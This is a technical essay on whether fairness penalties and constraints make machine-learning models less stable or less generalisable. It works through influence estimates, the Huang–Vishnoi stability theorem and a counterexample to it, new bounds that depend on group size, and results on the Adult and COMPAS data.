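The following illustration uses invented numbers to show how the two effects combine. A model has a single weight w, and the groups differ by v on average in its only feature. Training minimises

(w − a)² + μ(w·v)²

where a is the weight that best fits the data. The solution is w = a/(1 + μv²).

Both a and v are estimates from the training sample. Suppose their true values are 1, with a standard error of 0.01 for a and 0.045 for v. If individual values have a standard deviation of 1, these are roughly the errors of an average over 10,000 people and an average over 500. To a first approximation, the spread of w between training samples is then

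√[ (0.01/(1 + μ))² + (0.045 · 2μ/(1 + μ)²)² ]

The last two columns of the table give the approximate change in w after deleting one record that lies a standard deviation from the average.

| Penalty μ | Weight w | Spread of w between samples | Effect of one record in group A (9,500 people) | Effect of one record in group B (500 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.010 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
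| 1 | 0.5 | 0.023 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 0.00003 | 0.0004 |

As μ increases, instability rises to more than twice its original level near μ = 1, then falls, dropping below the original level at about μ = 7. So two experiments with the same penalty could reach opposite conclusions just because they used different values of μ.

The overall spread also doesn't show how a record's influence changes in each group. At μ = 9, the model varies less between samples than it did without a penalty, but a group B record has about four times its original influence, and a group A record has about a third of its original influence. The influence of a group B record doesn't return to its original level until μ is about 40, and by then w is only 0.025.

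A strong penalty makes this model stable largely by shrinking its only weight towards zero. A model with more features can equalise the groups' average scores without shrinking to zero, and then stability may not return. Suppose there is a second feature whose true average is the same in both groups. Training now minimises

(w₁ − a₁)² + (w₂ − a₂)² + μ(w₁v₁ + w₂v₂)²

with true values a₁ = a₂ = 1, v₁ = 1 and v₂ = 0, and the same standard errors as before. The spread of w₁ is 0.010 at μ = 0, 0.032 at μ = 1 and 0.041 at μ = 9, and it approaches 0.045 as μ grows further. The spread of w₂ rises in much the same way.

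This happens because a strong penalty forces the gap in the training sample almost to zero. In any sample, the groups' averages on the second feature differ slightly by chance, and w₁ must offset that difference. The penalty strongly limits how far the model can move along the direction that separates the groups, but that direction is an estimate based largely on 500 people. A ridge term limits the problem because it adds the same curvature in every direction, whatever the sample.

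### Steadier scores, less steady decisions

Even when a penalty makes scores steadier, it may make decisions less steady, because it can also leave more applicants close to the threshold.

Suppose applicants' scores follow a normal distribution centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 1. If retraining moves every score by 0.010 in the same direction, about 0.4 per cent of applicants get a different decision. If a penalty reduces that movement to 0.008 but also cuts the standard deviation to 0.1, the same tenfold reduction as for the single weight in the example above, about 3.2 per cent of applicants get a different decision. That is eight times as many, even though each score moves less.

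A fairness penalty can also move the threshold to a more crowded part of the score range. *Fairness Increases Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tran, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves this for a simple case in which a classifier uses a single threshold to tell apart two equally large groups, one with much more varied scores than the other. Fairness here means equal error rates. Of all the thresholds between the two group means, the fair one has the smallest average distance to the people it classifies.

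One of their illustrations has group means of −1 and 1 and standard deviations of 1 and 5. Their formulas give 0.79 as the most accurate cut-off, which misclassifies 4 per cent of one group and 48 per cent of the other. The fair cut-off, −0.67, misclassifies 37 per cent of each. The average distance to the cut-off falls only from 2.9 to 2.5, but the density of people at the cut-off nearly triples, so a small error in placing it would change nearly three times as many labels.

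Tran and colleagues studied attackers who alter a person's features, not changes in the training data. Distance to the threshold matters in both cases, but their proof covers only equal error rates in this artificial setting. Under demographic parity, a threshold could just as well move to where there are fewer examples.

### When fairness and accuracy pull in opposite directions

Wang, Wang and Liu split a record's influence into a loss part and a fairness part in *Understanding Instance-Level Impact of Fairness Constraints*. Instead of using the curvature, they estimate the effect of deleting record i by undoing one small training step of size η. The score of person j then changes by approximately

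(η/N) · Θ(i, j) · [ slope of i's loss + μ · slope of i's fairness term ]

Both slopes are taken with respect to i's score. Θ(i, j) is the product of the two people's score gradients, and it is large when a parameter change that moves one score also moves the other. The formula applies only when the fairness measure splits into one term per record.

The two parts conflict when their slopes have opposite signs. For demographic parity, the fairness slope is +1 in the group with the higher average score and −1 in the other. If group A scores higher, the penalty pushes A's scores down and B's up, whether or not the borrowers repaid. The table uses logistic loss and μ = 0.3 to compare four borrowers, each of whom has a 30 per cent chance of repayment according to the model.

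| Training record | Push from the loss | Push from the penalty | Combined push on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group B, repaid | Up 0.7 | Up 0.3 | Up 1.0 |
| Group B, defaulted | Down 0.3 | Up 0.3 | None |
| Group A, repaid | Up 0.7 | Down 0.3 | Up 0.4 |
| Group A, defaulted | Down 0.3 | Down 0.3 | Down 0.6 |

In this example the penalty redistributes influence without changing the total, since the sizes of the pushes add up to 2.0 with or without it. The defaulter in group B loses all influence. With μ = 1, the value in the researchers' experiments, that defaulter's record would push scores up by 0.7, so a default would count in favour of similar applicants.

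Neither of the two opposed effects appears in this formula, because it leaves out the inverse curvature and gives every record a weight of 1/N. The weights are equal because the fairness measure divides each group's total score by N instead of by the group's own size. This makes it a poor measure of parity when the groups are unequal in size. If 9,500 people in group A and 500 in group B all score 0.5, the measure is 0.45 even though the groups' average scores are identical. The researchers avoided this problem on the Adult data by resampling to balance the groups.

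They also consider a penalty on the covariance between group and score, which does reach zero in that case. Under this penalty, a member of B has 19 times the weight of a member of A, but still slightly less than 1/N. The small-group effect remains, because μ would have to be 21 times as large to narrow the gap between average scores as strongly as a direct penalty on that gap, and the weight of a member of B would then be 1/n_B again.

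The experiments tested whether influence scores can identify records that matter for fairness. For each data set, the researchers trained a model on all the records and removed those with the least influence on fairness. They then trained a new model on the rest, with a parity penalty. For comparison, they also removed records at random or by their influence on the loss.

On Adult, the best compromise between accuracy and fairness came from keeping only 20 to 40 per cent of the records. With less than 10 per cent, the gap between groups widened again. On the CelebA photographs, the gap narrowed steadily as more images were removed, but accuracy fell sharply once less than 20 per cent remained. On a set of online comments labelled for toxicity, the classifier became uninformative at about the same percentage.

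These results suggest that a minority of records accounts for most of a model's gain in fairness, which would make the model more sensitive to changes in those records, but the researchers didn't test that. They checked their formula on 1,000 random pairs of training and test records, and its estimates had a correlation close to 1 with the actual change in score. However, they measured that change after a single training step, and fully retraining the model without the training record could give a different result.

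### Later work and the limits of the estimates

Later studies mostly use influence functions to make models fairer rather than to test whether fair models are more sensitive to their training data. *Fair Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2022) estimates each record's effect on the gap between groups and uses the estimates to correct a trained model without refitting it. *Soft Weighted Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses the sign of the estimate, which indicates whether deleting the record would make the model more or less fair. *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) constructs alternative training sets to check whether biased labels affected the prediction for one person.

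Yang and colleagues compare each record's influence on the two groups and give less weight to records that widen the difference between them. In tests with logistic regression on seven data sets and four fairness measures, the more flexible version of their method cut unfairness by more than half in 19 of 28 cases. Some records can get a weight of zero, so the new model may use fewer people's records than the original. Yang and colleagues don't report whether this made the model less stable.

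Privacy research offers an indirect test of a record's influence, because an influential record may be easier for an attacker to detect. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) measured how well attackers could tell whether a given person's record was in the training data. Fairness methods did not consistently make this easier. The effect depended on the type of model, the size of the subgroup and the method, as one would expect if fairness methods can either raise or lower a record's influence.

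For deep networks, the estimates are less reliable. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) reviews evidence that they can differ from the results of actual retraining, and that much of the difference comes from randomness in training. If deleting a record changes the model less than changing the random seed does, a single retraining run cannot reveal the record's effect.

Constraints create a further difficulty because deleting a record can change which models satisfy them. Wang and colleagues give an example with three records and two weights, where the squares of the weights may add up to at most 0.5. The trained weights are (0.5, 0.5), which is at the limit. The ordinary formula predicts that deleting one record will raise the first weight to 0.75 and leave the second unchanged, which breaks the limit. Retraining gives (0.63, 0.32), so the second weight falls by more than the first one rises.

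Their alternative estimates how the solution moves while staying within the limit. In image classifiers with fairness constraints, it closely predicted how the test loss would change if some data were deleted and the model retrained.

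## Can a fair learner be proved stable?

A ridge term provably makes a fair learner stable, as long as the fairness requirement doesn't depend on the training data. Huang and Vishnoi proved this in 2019 for learners with a fairness constraint. But in practice a bank estimates the gap between groups from its training records, so replacing a record changes the requirement as well as the loss. The 2019 proof doesn't account for this, and its conclusion is false for a constraint that requires a gap of exactly zero. A similar proof works for a smooth penalty, but the bound has an extra term that depends on group size.

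### The theorem

Huang and Vishnoi's learner solves

minimise over f: (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, zᵢ) + λ‖f‖² subject to Ω(f) ≤ 0

where Ω already includes any permitted unfairness. They assume that Ω and the loss are convex and that training finds the exact minimum. The loss may change by at most σ when the score changes by 1. This slope σ is 1 for logistic loss, and 4 for squared loss if scores stay between −1 and 1. No applicant's feature vector may be longer than κ. (For kernel models, which compare applicants through a similarity function, a similar limit applies to that function.) The learner then has uniform stability

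β = σ²κ²/(λN)

With N = 10,000, λ = 0.01 and σ = κ = 1, replacing one record changes the loss on any applicant by at most 0.01. The permitted unfairness doesn't appear in the formula, so by this account a learner is as stable under a strict constraint as under a loose one or none.

Linear models have a slightly better bound, G²/(λN), where G is the largest gradient of the loss among models that meet the constraint. G is at most σκ. One of the paper's examples, with σ = ½, is the loss that counts wrong labels, but that loss isn't convex, so the theorem doesn't cover it.

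### The proof

Let F be the training objective on S (average loss plus ridge term) and F′ the objective on S′, which contains z′ in place of z. Let f and f′ be the corresponding solutions.

The ridge term gives F a minimum amount of curvature. Since f is the best permitted model for S, moving from f to any other permitted model raises F by at least λ times the squared distance. The same holds for f′ and F′:

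F(f′) − F(f) ≥ λ‖f − f′‖² and F′(f) − F′(f′) ≥ λ‖f − f′‖²

Adding the two inequalities cancels everything except the losses on the swapped records:

2λ‖f − f′‖² ≤ (1/N) · [ L(f′, z) − L(f, z) + L(f, z′) − L(f′, z′) ]

The two models' scores for any one person differ by at most κ‖f − f′‖, so their losses differ by at most σκ‖f − f′‖. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2σκ‖f − f′‖/N. Dividing both sides by 2λ‖f − f′‖ gives

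‖f − f′‖ ≤ σκ/(λN)

Multiplying by κ bounds the change in any score, and multiplying again by σ bounds the change in any loss, which is the theorem.

The constraint matters only in the first pair of inequalities. The gradient is zero at an unconstrained minimum, but the best permitted model may lie at the edge of the permitted set, where the gradient is not zero. Because the permitted set is convex, the straight path from f to any other permitted model stays inside it, so F cannot start to fall along that path.

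Real training stops slightly short of the minimum. If each run ends within ε of it, the bound on the distance between the models grows by 2ε. According to *Uniform Stability for First-Order Empirical Risk Minimization*, getting very close to the minimum takes almost no extra computation when the objective is smooth and regularised.

### Choosing the ridge weight

A heavy ridge term makes the model stable but fits the data less well. Let f* be the fair model with the lowest true loss, and suppose its norm is at most B. By the swap argument, the trained model's true loss exceeds its training loss by at most β on average. Its training loss, in turn, is at most the training loss of f* plus λB², because otherwise f* would have been a better solution. On average, the training loss of f* is its true loss. So the trained model's expected true loss exceeds that of f* by at most

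σ²κ²/(λN) + λB²

The table gives both terms for N = 10,000 and σ = κ = B = 1.

| Ridge weight λ | Stability term | Ridge term's cost | Bound on excess loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

The best choice is λ = σκ/(B√N), which makes the two terms equal. But β then shrinks like 1/√N instead of 1/N, which is too slow for Bousquet and Elisseeff's guarantee for a single training run. Huang and Vishnoi instead use a newer theorem by Vitaly Feldman and Jan Vondrák, which bounds the difference between true and training loss by 8√((2β + 1/N) · ln(8/p)) with probability at least 1 − p. This bound goes to zero slowly as N grows. For the middle row of the table and p = 0.05, it is about 2.6, which is uninformative because a loss between 0 and 1 can't produce a difference greater than 1.

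Huang and Vishnoi's lemma for getting from loss to labels assumes that the score can't change much unless the loss does. Common losses satisfy this assumption poorly. The hinge loss of a support vector machine is zero for every confidently correct prediction, so the score can change there without changing the loss. Logistic loss is almost flat in the same region.

The lemma isn't needed here because the proof already bounds the change in score by σκ²/(λN). Only applicants within that distance of the threshold can get a different label. If scores are normally distributed around the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, a window of ±0.01 contains 0.8 per cent of applicants.

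Increasing λ narrows the window but also shrinks the scores. In a linear model without a separate intercept, the window's width and the scores are both proportional to 1/λ once the ridge term dominates. Beyond that point, increasing λ does not change the share of applicants in the window, so it no longer improves the guarantee for labels.

### When the constraint changes with the data

Huang and Vishnoi first write the constraint as Ω_S, a function of the training set, then drop the subscript for simplicity. Their conference slides likewise calculate the statistical rate from the training data. But the proof uses the same Ω for both data sets. Its first pair of inequalities requires f′ to satisfy the constraint for S, and f the constraint for S′. When the constraint depends on the data, each model is guaranteed to satisfy only the constraint for the data set it was trained on.

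A small example shows that this gap can't always be closed. A linear model has two features and weights θ, and the groups' average scores must be exactly equal. This means θ·d = 0, where d is again the difference between the groups' average features. Group B has 500 members and d = (0, 0.002). Only the first feature predicts repayment, and training gives the weights (1, 0), which meet the constraint.

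Replacing one member of group B with someone whose first feature is 1 lower and whose second is 1 higher changes the difference to d = (0.002, 0), so the constraint forces the first weight to zero. The model loses its only useful feature, and the score of an applicant whose first feature is 1 drops from 1 to 0. The same jump happens with 50,000 people in group B if d starts at (0, 0.00002). More data doesn't prevent the jump, so the theorem is false for this kind of constraint.

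Such samples are rare, because the groups' averages must almost coincide, but uniform stability must hold for every possible training set. A small tolerance removes the problem in this example. If the gap may be up to 0.01, the weights (1, 0) satisfy the constraint before and after the replacement.

The bound on excess loss has the same weakness. It compares the trained model with f*, which must satisfy the constraint on the training sample. But a model that gives both groups equal average scores in the population will usually show a small gap in any sample.

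The theorem does hold if the bank fixes Ω in advance, for example by calculating the groups' averages on a separate reference sample and keeping them when it retrains. Sampling error in the reference data would still affect the constraint, but replacing a training record would not.

Huang and Vishnoi extend their guarantee to fairness penalties, arguing that some μ makes a penalty equivalent to a constraint. The proof works directly if μ and Ω are both fixed, because the penalty then cancels, but a penalty that depends on the training data doesn't cancel.

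### A bound for a squared penalty

For a linear model with the squared penalty μ(θ·d)², the leftover part is small enough to control. This bound isn't in Huang and Vishnoi's paper, but it follows the same steps. Every model is now permitted, so the first pair of inequalities holds whatever the data. Let d′ be the difference between the groups' averages after the replacement. Adding the inequalities gives

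2λ‖θ − θ′‖² ≤ (2σκ/N) · ‖θ − θ′‖ + μ · [ D(θ) − D(θ′) ]

where D(θ) = (θ·d′)² − (θ·d)² is the change in the squared gap for a given model. It factorises into

D(θ) = (θ·(d′ − d)) · (θ·(d′ + d))

Two feature vectors of length κ are at most 2κ apart, so replacing a record within group g moves that group's average by at most 2κ/n_g. That limits the length of d′ − d, while d′ + d is at most 4κ long. If θ and θ′ have length at most B, the slope of D is at most 2 · (2κ/n_g) · 4κ · B = 16Bκ²/n_g. D(θ) and D(θ′) therefore differ by at most that slope times ‖θ − θ′‖, and dividing by 2λ‖θ − θ′‖ gives

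‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ σκ/(λN) + 8μBκ²/(λn_g)

The bound on the loss is σκ times this. For logistic loss, B is at most √(ln 2/(2λ)), or 5.9 when λ = 0.01. This follows from comparing the trained model with one whose weights are all zero.

So a fair learner can be stable even when it estimates the gap from its own training data, but the guarantee depends on the size of the group as well as the size of the whole sample. If group B has 500 of the bank's 10,000 borrowers, with λ = 0.01 and σ = κ = μ = B = 1, the loss term is 0.01 and the penalty term is 1.6. A bound this large is nearly useless, since two vectors of length 1 can't be more than 2 apart. It is this large mostly because it allows the groups' averages to be as far apart as the features permit. If they are at most v apart in both samples, 8κ² becomes 4κv, and with v = 0.1 the penalty term falls to 0.08, which is still eight times the loss term.

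The bound also rises steadily with μ, although the true effect may not. In the earlier example with a single weight, suppose a replacement in group B moves the difference between the groups by 0.002. The same reasoning limits the change in the weight to 0.002 at μ = 1 and 0.0036 at μ = 9, but the actual changes are about 0.001 and 0.0004. These limits are too high by a factor of 1 + μ because the proof leaves out the curvature that the penalty adds. A longer argument that includes it gives a bound that grows with √μ.

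Balancing the penalty term against λB² suggests a ridge weight of order 1/√n_g. For a group of 500 among 10,000 records, that is about 4.5 times as large as the usual 1/√N, ignoring constants.

With a penalty based on equalised odds, each average covers even fewer people, because they must share both a group and a label. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* proves a related result for a fixed model. Replacing one record changes the model's fairness measure by at most 2/(n + 2), where n is the size of the smallest such subgroup. If only 50 people in group B defaulted, one replacement could move the measure by nearly 0.04 even before retraining.

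Limiting how far the parameters move also limits how far the true gap can move. *Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) proves that common group fairness measures change continuously with the parameters, so two models with close enough parameters have similar fairness. How close they must be depends on the model.

### Absolute gaps and hard limits

An absolute-value penalty, μ|θ·d|, is harder to handle because it pushes the gap toward zero equally hard however small the gap is. For example, suppose the loss and the ridge term together equal 0.01 · ‖θ − (1, 0)‖², so that the weights are (1, 0) without a penalty. Group B has 500 members, and replacing one of them changes d from (0, 0.006) to (0.002, 0.006). Before the replacement, the weights are (1, 0) under every requirement in the table.

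| Fairness requirement | Weights after the replacement | Size of the change | How the worst case shrinks as the group grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared penalty, μ = 1 | (0.9996, −0.0012) | 0.001 | 1/n_g |
| Absolute penalty, μ = 1 | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.32 | 1/√n_g |
| Gap of exactly zero | (0.9, −0.3) | 0.32 | Does not shrink |
| Gap of at most 0.01 | (1, 0) | 0 | 1/√n_g or faster |

One record has turned d by 18 degrees because the groups' averages were so close. The old weights now produce a gap of 0.002. The squared penalty on this gap is only 0.000004, so the weights hardly move. The absolute penalty is strong enough to force the gap back to zero, so the weights turn with d, as they do under an exact constraint.

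The general bounds show the same difference. For an absolute penalty, the leftover part of the inequality is at most 4μκB/n_g. This doesn't shrink as θ and θ′ approach each other, and solving the inequality leaves a square root:

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ σκ/(λN) + √(2μκB/(λn_g))

This slow rate can occur. With 50,000 people in group B and a suitably small d, one record could still move the weights by 0.03, so making the group 100 times as large reduces the worst case only tenfold.

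For a constraint with tolerance δ, the proof needs one more step. A model that meets the limit on S has a gap of at most δ + 2κB/n_g on S′. Multiplying its weights by δ/(δ + 2κB/n_g) brings the gap back within the limit. Comparing each solution with a slightly shrunken copy of the other repairs the first pair of inequalities, at the cost of a small error. The resulting bound is

‖θ − θ′‖ ≤ σκ/(λN) + √(2κB²(σκ + 2λB)/(λδn_g))

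A learner with a strict constraint is therefore harder to prove stable than one with a loose constraint, contrary to the original theorem. Smooth losses may allow a faster rate than this bound gives.

### Later theorems

Much of the research on constraints estimated from data is about whether they still hold for new people, including *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints* (2018) and *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (Xue, Sun and Yurochkin, 2023). Stability has received less attention, but several general theorems apply at least in part.

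*Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2019) considers learners that use the sample to decide which models to allow and then choose one of them. The allowed sets are β-stable if, when one record is replaced, every model in the old set has a counterpart in the new set whose loss on any example differs by at most β. By the shrinking argument above, a parity constraint with tolerance δ meets this definition with β = 2σκ²B²/(δn_g). The example with weights (1, 0) shows that a parity constraint with zero tolerance does not meet it.

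Foster and colleagues prove that such stability helps keep a model's loss on new data close to its training loss, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner will choose a similar model from each set. Their bound on the chosen model's stability includes the largest difference in loss between any two allowed models, and a parity constraint usually allows many very different models.

Ordinary stability theorems for gradient descent don't cover a squared parity penalty, because it is a function of an average. Yang, Wei and colleagues study objectives of this form in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Compositional Gradient Descent Algorithms* (2023). They measure the effect of replacing one of the n records in the outer average separately from the effect of replacing one of the m records in the inner average. For strongly convex objectives, the two effects together are of order 1/n +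 1/m, plus terms that depend on the step sizes and the number of steps. If m is replaced by the size of the smaller group, this has the same form as the bound for the squared penalty.

The theorem assumes that the two sets of records are independent, but a fairness penalty uses the same borrowers for the loss and the group averages. Training may also be slow. For 10,000 records, with strong convexity, the number of steps in the guarantees is on the order of 46,000 for the faster of two algorithms and 4.6 million for the slower, ignoring constants. Without strong convexity, the figures are 10 billion and 100 trillion.

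Another approach is to turn the constraint into a game. One player adjusts the model to reduce the objective, and the other adjusts a multiplier that makes unfairness more expensive. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems*, analyse training that picks one random record at each step, moves the model downhill and moves the multiplier uphill. If the objective has curvature of at least ρ for both players, replacing one record changes their positions after t steps by at most

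(2√2 · G/ρ) · √( ln(et)/t + 1/(N(N − 2)) )

on average, where G is now the largest gradient for either player. After about N² steps this is close to G/(ρN), apart from a logarithmic factor. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Saddle Point Problems*, had already used stability to prove a generalisation bound of order 1/N for exact solutions of such games.

A parity constraint lacks the curvature that the strong guarantee for games requires, because the multiplier v enters the objective linearly. Subtracting (ρ/2)v² from the objective would supply that curvature, but it would also turn the constraint into a squared penalty with μ = 1/(2ρ), because the largest value of v · gap − (ρ/2)v² over v is gap²/(2ρ).

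G also depends on the group size. Writing the gap as an average over all 10,000 borrowers means giving each of the 500 members of group B a weight of 20. This can make G about 20 times as large, and the penalty's share of the bound G/(ρN) becomes proportional to 1/n_g.

Lei and colleagues prove a stability bound of order √t/N + 1/√N for smooth objectives, even without strong curvature, when the step size is 1/√t. This improves on *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020), whose bounds for the same kind of training grow exponentially with the number of steps.

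Neural networks usually train on mini-batches, and a squared gap calculated on a small batch is too large on average because it includes sampling noise. Suppose a batch has 190 people from group A and 10 from group B, and the features are uncorrelated with a variance of 1 in each group. The expected penalty is then

μ(θ·d)² + μ(1/190 + 1/10) · ‖θ‖²

The second part is a ridge term with a weight of about 0.1μ. With μ = 1, this weight is ten times the λ of 0.01 used above, so mini-batch training may make a squared penalty more stable than the full-data version for a linear model. Theory for biased gradients is recent. *Generalization Analysis of Biased Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* (2026) reports that no earlier work had analysed how two such methods generalise in games. One method clips large gradients, and the other estimates gradients from function values alone.

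Differential privacy, which adds noise to limit any one record's effect, is another route to stability. *Differentially Private Fair Binary Classifications* (Ghoukasian and Asoodeh, 2024) combines it with demographic parity.

### The experiment on the Adult data

Huang and Vishnoi tested the ridge term on three fair methods, using 45,222 records from the Adult data. They set aside 20 per cent of the records, about 9,000 people, as a fixed test set. They drew 50 random training samples from the remaining records, each containing 75 per cent of them, or about 27,000. Unlike in the 2018 benchmark, the test set never changed, so the variation came from the models.

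Two of the methods were the Zafar constraint and the Kamishima penalty from that benchmark. The third, by Naman Goel and colleagues, adds a different convex fairness penalty to logistic regression. Huang and Vishnoi trained each method with λ between 0 and 0.05. Each table cell gives the result for λ = 0, then for λ = 0.05. The spread is the standard deviation of the statistical rate over the 50 samples, in percentage points.

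| Method | Group attribute | Accuracy | Statistical rate | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zafar | Race | 84.4%, 83.8% | 0.577, 0.761 | 3.1, 1.2 |
| Zafar | Sex | 84.4%, 83.6% | 0.331, 0.469 | 4.1, 0.9 |
| Kamishima | Race | 85.0%, 83.5% | 0.571, 0.298 | 1.9, 1.5 |
| Kamishima | Sex | 85.0%, 83.5% | 0.266, 0.128 | 1.1, 0.5 |
| Goel | Race | 84.9%, 83.5% | 0.558, 0.753 | 2.0, 1.3 |
| Goel | Sex | 85.0%, 83.9% | 0.275, 0.234 | 1.0, 0.8 |

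The Zafar method with sex as the attribute showed the clearest improvement. Without a ridge term, two models trained on different samples differed on average on about 70 of roughly 9,000 test predictions, compared with about 25 at λ = 0.02. The spread of the statistical rate fell from 4.1 points to 1.1 at λ = 0.01, the smallest positive value tested. The model also became fairer, and no method lost more than 1.5 points of accuracy.

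Even the 70 changed predictions are less than 1 per cent of the test set, yet the fairness score varied a lot. Suppose the test set has 3,000 women and the model predicts a high income for 240 of them. If it predicts a high income for 30 more women and the men's rate stays the same, the statistical rate rises by 4.1 points, from 0.331 to 0.372.

The ridge term made the Kamishima method much less fair. As λ rose to 0.05, its statistical rate fell from 0.571 to 0.298 for race and from 0.266 to 0.128 for sex. The spread shrank partly because the rate fell. For sex, the standard deviation was about 4 per cent of the mean both with and without the ridge term, and for race it rose from 3 to 5 per cent. The Zafar method's improvement can't be explained this way, because its statistical rate went up while the spread went down.

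The ridge term could cut disagreement by about half in all three methods, but disagreement didn't fall steadily as λ increased. For example, when the Zafar method was used with sex as the protected attribute, λ = 0.03 gave better accuracy, fairness and stability than λ = 0.05. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that a classifier with smaller parameters may be more sensitive to the choice of sample. This fits the calculation above, in which a heavy ridge term shrinks the scores as fast as it limits their movement.

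The theorem can't predict these figures. For logistic loss with λ = 0.02 and 27,000 records, it limits the effect of replacing one record to about 0.002κ². Two training samples differ in nearly 7,000 records, so the total bound is about 12κ², which is too large to be useful.

The experiment also doesn't show that fairness caused the instability. With sex as the attribute and no ridge term, the spread was 4.1 points for the Zafar method but about 1 point for the other two, so it varies widely among fair methods. The reported results don't include a classifier without a fairness component, and ordinary logistic regression might have had the same spread and benefited just as much from the ridge term.

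## Does fairness achieved in training carry over to new people?

Fairness achieved in training often carries over only in part. A bank can train its model to approve two groups at equal rates in the training records and still approve them at different rates among new applicants. Some of the difference is chance, because past borrowers are an imperfect sample of future applicants. The rest is overfitting, because the model was chosen partly for having a small gap in approval rates on those records. Both problems are worse when one group is small.

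Whether fairness carries over to new people is a separate question from whether individual predictions are stable. Retraining can change many decisions without changing the gap between groups. A bank that never retrains its model has stable predictions, but a gap of zero in its records could still be due to chance.

### Why the smallest group matters most

Take a model that the bank fixed before seeing the data and that approves about half of each group. The standard error of its measured gap is

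√(0.25/n_A + 0.25/n_B)

| Records from group A | Records from group B | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 9,500 | 500 | 2.3 points |
| 19,000 | 500 | 2.3 points |
| 9,500 | 1,000 | 1.7 points |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 point |

In the first row, group B's 500 records account for 95 per cent of the variance, so doubling the number of records from group A would barely reduce it. Equal opportunity counts only people who repaid, so it is measured on even fewer records. *Fairness Through Regularization for Learning to Rank* (2021) proves that, for a fixed model, the measured equal opportunity gap is within 2√(ln(8/p)/(N·s)) of the true one with probability at least 1 − p, where N is the number of records and s is the share in the rarest combination of group and label. With 100,000 records and s = 2.5 per cent, the limit is 9 percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. The proof requires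 a large sample, and 10,000 records with the same s would not be enough.

Training makes the problem worse because it searches through many models. Suppose the bank tests 100 models on the data in the first row of the table, and each has a true gap of 5 points. If their measurement errors were independent, the chance that at least one model showed a gap of less than half a point would be about 80 per cent. The bank would choose that model, and its gap among new applicants would still be 5 points.

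Some theorems allow for this search by bounding the error of every model in a class at once. *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) gives a bound for each group's error rate, of order

√((ln(1/p) + D·ln n_g)/n_g)

where D is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the class of models is. For a linear classifier with ten features, D is 11, and the bound for a group of 500 is about 3.6 times the bound for a group of 9,500.

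### Overfitting in neural networks

A large neural network can fit its training data perfectly. Its true positive rate is then 100 per cent and its false positive rate is zero in every group, so it satisfies equalised odds in training however unfair it is to new people. A penalty for violating equalised odds is therefore zero and can't make the network fairer. *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021) gives this as one reason why constraints that often carry over in simpler models fail in deep networks. Applying the constraint to separate data doesn't necessarily help, because the network can overfit to that data too. *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks* (2023), reviewing such experiments, reports that networks trained with fairness constraints could be less fair on test data than an unconstrained baseline.

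*Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* measures the effect at different sample sizes. For each training size n, the researchers drew 21 sets of 2n records and randomly split each set into training and test halves 50 times, giving 1,050 runs per setting. On COMPAS, they compared ordinary training with three penalties for demographic parity, called DiffDP, HSIC and Kamishima. DiffDP penalises the gap between the groups' average scores, and HSIC penalises statistical dependence between score and group.

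All four methods had a larger fairness gap on test data than in training, particularly when data was scarce. Compared with ordinary training, some penalties narrowed this difference slightly, but others widened it, in some cases doubling it. So a fairness penalty can make the gap in training a less reliable guide to the gap for new people. The penalised model isn't necessarily less fair, because its gap in training may have been much smaller.

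The researchers also tried balancing each training batch so that half of it came from each group. The table gives the average demographic parity gap, in percentage points, on COMPAS test data with sex as the group attribute. Each cell shows the result with ordinary batches, then with balanced ones.

| Penalty | 250 training records | 1,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 5.6, 4.2 | 3.5, 0.9 | 2.6, 0.3 |
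| HSIC | 10.1, 5.9 | 10.1, 2.2 | 9.8, 0.8 |
| Kamishima | 12.8, 10.6 | 13.8, 12.5 | 13.6, 12.6 |

With ordinary batches, more data reduced the DiffDP gap by 50%. The test halves also grew, so part of that drop probably comes from less noise in the test score. The HSIC gap stayed near 10 points with ten times as much data. Overfitting should shrink as the sample grows, so most of that gap must be unfairness that the penalty never removed.

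The researchers present the gains from balancing as support for their theory that fairness carries over less well when groups are unequal in size. But balanced batches change the penalty without adding any women to the training set. In its simplest form, HSIC is the squared covariance between score and group, so going from one-fifth women to one-half raises the penalty on a given gap by a factor of about 2.4. Balancing could therefore work largely by strengthening the penalty or making it less noisy. Balancing also did little for the Kamishima penalty.

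### How much the model reveals about its data

The theory in the same paper concerns the average difference between a trained model's gap on a fresh sample and its gap on the training sample, where both samples have the same size. Chance inflates both gaps equally if the model was fixed in advance, so any difference that remains is due to overfitting. In its simplest form, the bound for demographic parity is

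average difference ≤ √( (N/2) · E[(1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2))²] · I(W; V) )

W is the trained model, and V consists of the features and group memberships of the training records. Their mutual information, I(W; V), measures how much an observer can learn about V from the model, and is zero if the model doesn't depend on V. V excludes the labels because demographic parity doesn't depend on them.

The bound depends on the group sizes through the effect of replacing one record. With the model held fixed, replacing one record can change the measured gap by at most β = 1/(n_A + 2) + 1/(n_B + 2). The Efron–Stein inequality adds up the squared effects of replacing each record in turn and limits the variance of the measured gap to Nβ²/4. The bound then combines this variance with how closely the model depends on the data. In Bousquet and Elisseeff's theory, uniform stability measures this dependence.

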